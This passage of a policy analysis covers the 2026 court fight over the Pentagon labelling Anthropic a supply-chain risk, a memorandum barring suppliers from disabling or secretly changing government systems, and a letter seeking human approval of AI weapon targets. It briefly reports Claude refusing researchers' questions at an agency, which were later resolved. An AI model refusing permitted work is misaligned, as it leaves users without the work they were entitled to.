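The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent. A Republican president had nominated each of the three judges, so the split was not simply along party lines.

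The Pentagon had some evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. An officer planning a mission has good reason to want a tool that will not refuse halfway through. But Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it. The Pentagon also kept using that version after the designation. This is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to allow the company a proper hearing first, although the court considered the continued use limited.

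The security claim affected both how the judges decided the case and what they decided. According to Steptoe, the Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and thought it should read unclear parts of the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. It excused the lack of notice on grounds of urgency, noting that the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. In the theory's terms, these judges were an audience, and they accepted the claim by a majority of one.

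The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, the company petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, more former security officials supported Anthropic, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Panetta had also signed the 2021 letter on technology antitrust.

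On 18 November the administration asked the full court to refuse a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on, and the conflict with the California decision is a better reason to expect a rehearing.

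The petition seemed to be pending as of early December, so Anthropic had won one case and was losing the other. It was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain because the government needed only one valid designation.

By then Trump had also answered, in a June memorandum, the question the letter's signers had put to Congress. The memorandum requires the security agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The first requirement is reasonable for equipment in the field, but the second could punish a supplier for insisting on limits that it had openly written into its contract. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance",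 but the executive makes the initial interpretation of what is lawful.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

On 3 June 2026, Brad Carson, Mark Beall and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, wrote to the same committees about the annual defence bill. Carson and Beall had worked at the Pentagon. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked Congress to require a human operator to approve each target of an AI-enabled weapon, with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The House committee was due to work on the bill the next day.

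The three men wrote that federal law did not clearly stop an AI weapon from choosing and killing a person without real human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on such weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define the phrase. They also warned that the department could rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Two days later Trump ordered the department, in a memorandum, to update it within 90 days. Horowitz considered an update sensible and already expected, so the timing was probably a coincidence. The order still illustrated the signers' point, since a president can revise a directive, but not a statute, without Congress.

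The signers had some political support. Their letter quoted Vice President Vance, who had said in a speech on 28 May that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. Americans for Responsible Innovation also publicised its own poll, in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. That is easy to agree with in general, but the proposal is harder to apply when dozens of drones are attacking a ship and a human may have only seconds to approve each shot. The signers insisted that they did not want to limit a commander's authority to fight, but they did not discuss this case.

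It is unclear whether Congress adopted any of their language. The defence bill was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add safeguards to it. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revised directive, which was due in early September.

On 30 September, without waiting for Congress to decide, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply robotic and autonomous systems for all the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019.

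### Former officials as a check on the agencies

The June letter concerns military systems, and the earlier one concerns a military contract. Neither supports a civilian AI safety law, but both show former officials resisting the agencies they once served. That is useful context for other former officials' proposals to give those agencies power over civilian models.

Hayden and Carson's experience prepares them better to judge the danger of an undefined power than to answer most questions about AI. They didn't need to know how well Claude writes code to see that danger. Hayden directed the NSA when it began warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. He knows how broadly an agency can read its lawful powers when a president wants results, and he is hard to dismiss as naive about threats. Carson was the Army's general counsel, so he can judge whether a vague directive will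 restrain anyone. Arthur was the Navy's surgeon general, and his career has less bearing on either subject.

The former officials had much less influence than the officials still in office. Hegseth could sign a determination and submit his evidence to the court, and the law required the judges to respect his judgement. The former officials could write to a committee, but it had no obligation to consider their views. Panetta and the others did put their views to the judges who will decide on the rehearing, but only after the Pentagon had spent more than six months removing Claude from its systems.

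Former officials also disagree about these limits. Nguyen sees the ban on remote "kill switches" as part of a sensible response to the government's dependence on a few companies, and Dees objected to a private firm having any veto over the armed forces. Both have a point, since voters did not choose Anthropic's managers or its rules. A law passed by Congress would address their concerns better than a contract can, and it would also address Hayden's.

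The dispute matters for people drafting civilian AI laws because several proposals would let an official suspend a model or delay its release, and a future official could use such a power against a company that had criticised the government. Court review helps, but judges in Washington resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour. Congress can reduce the risk of such misuse by defining the danger narrowly, saying whether the company's intentions matter, and requiring the government to prove its case to a judge before it acts. Anthropic, which had an obvious reason to want that last requirement, included it in its draft bill for cases where the government seeks to suspend a model.
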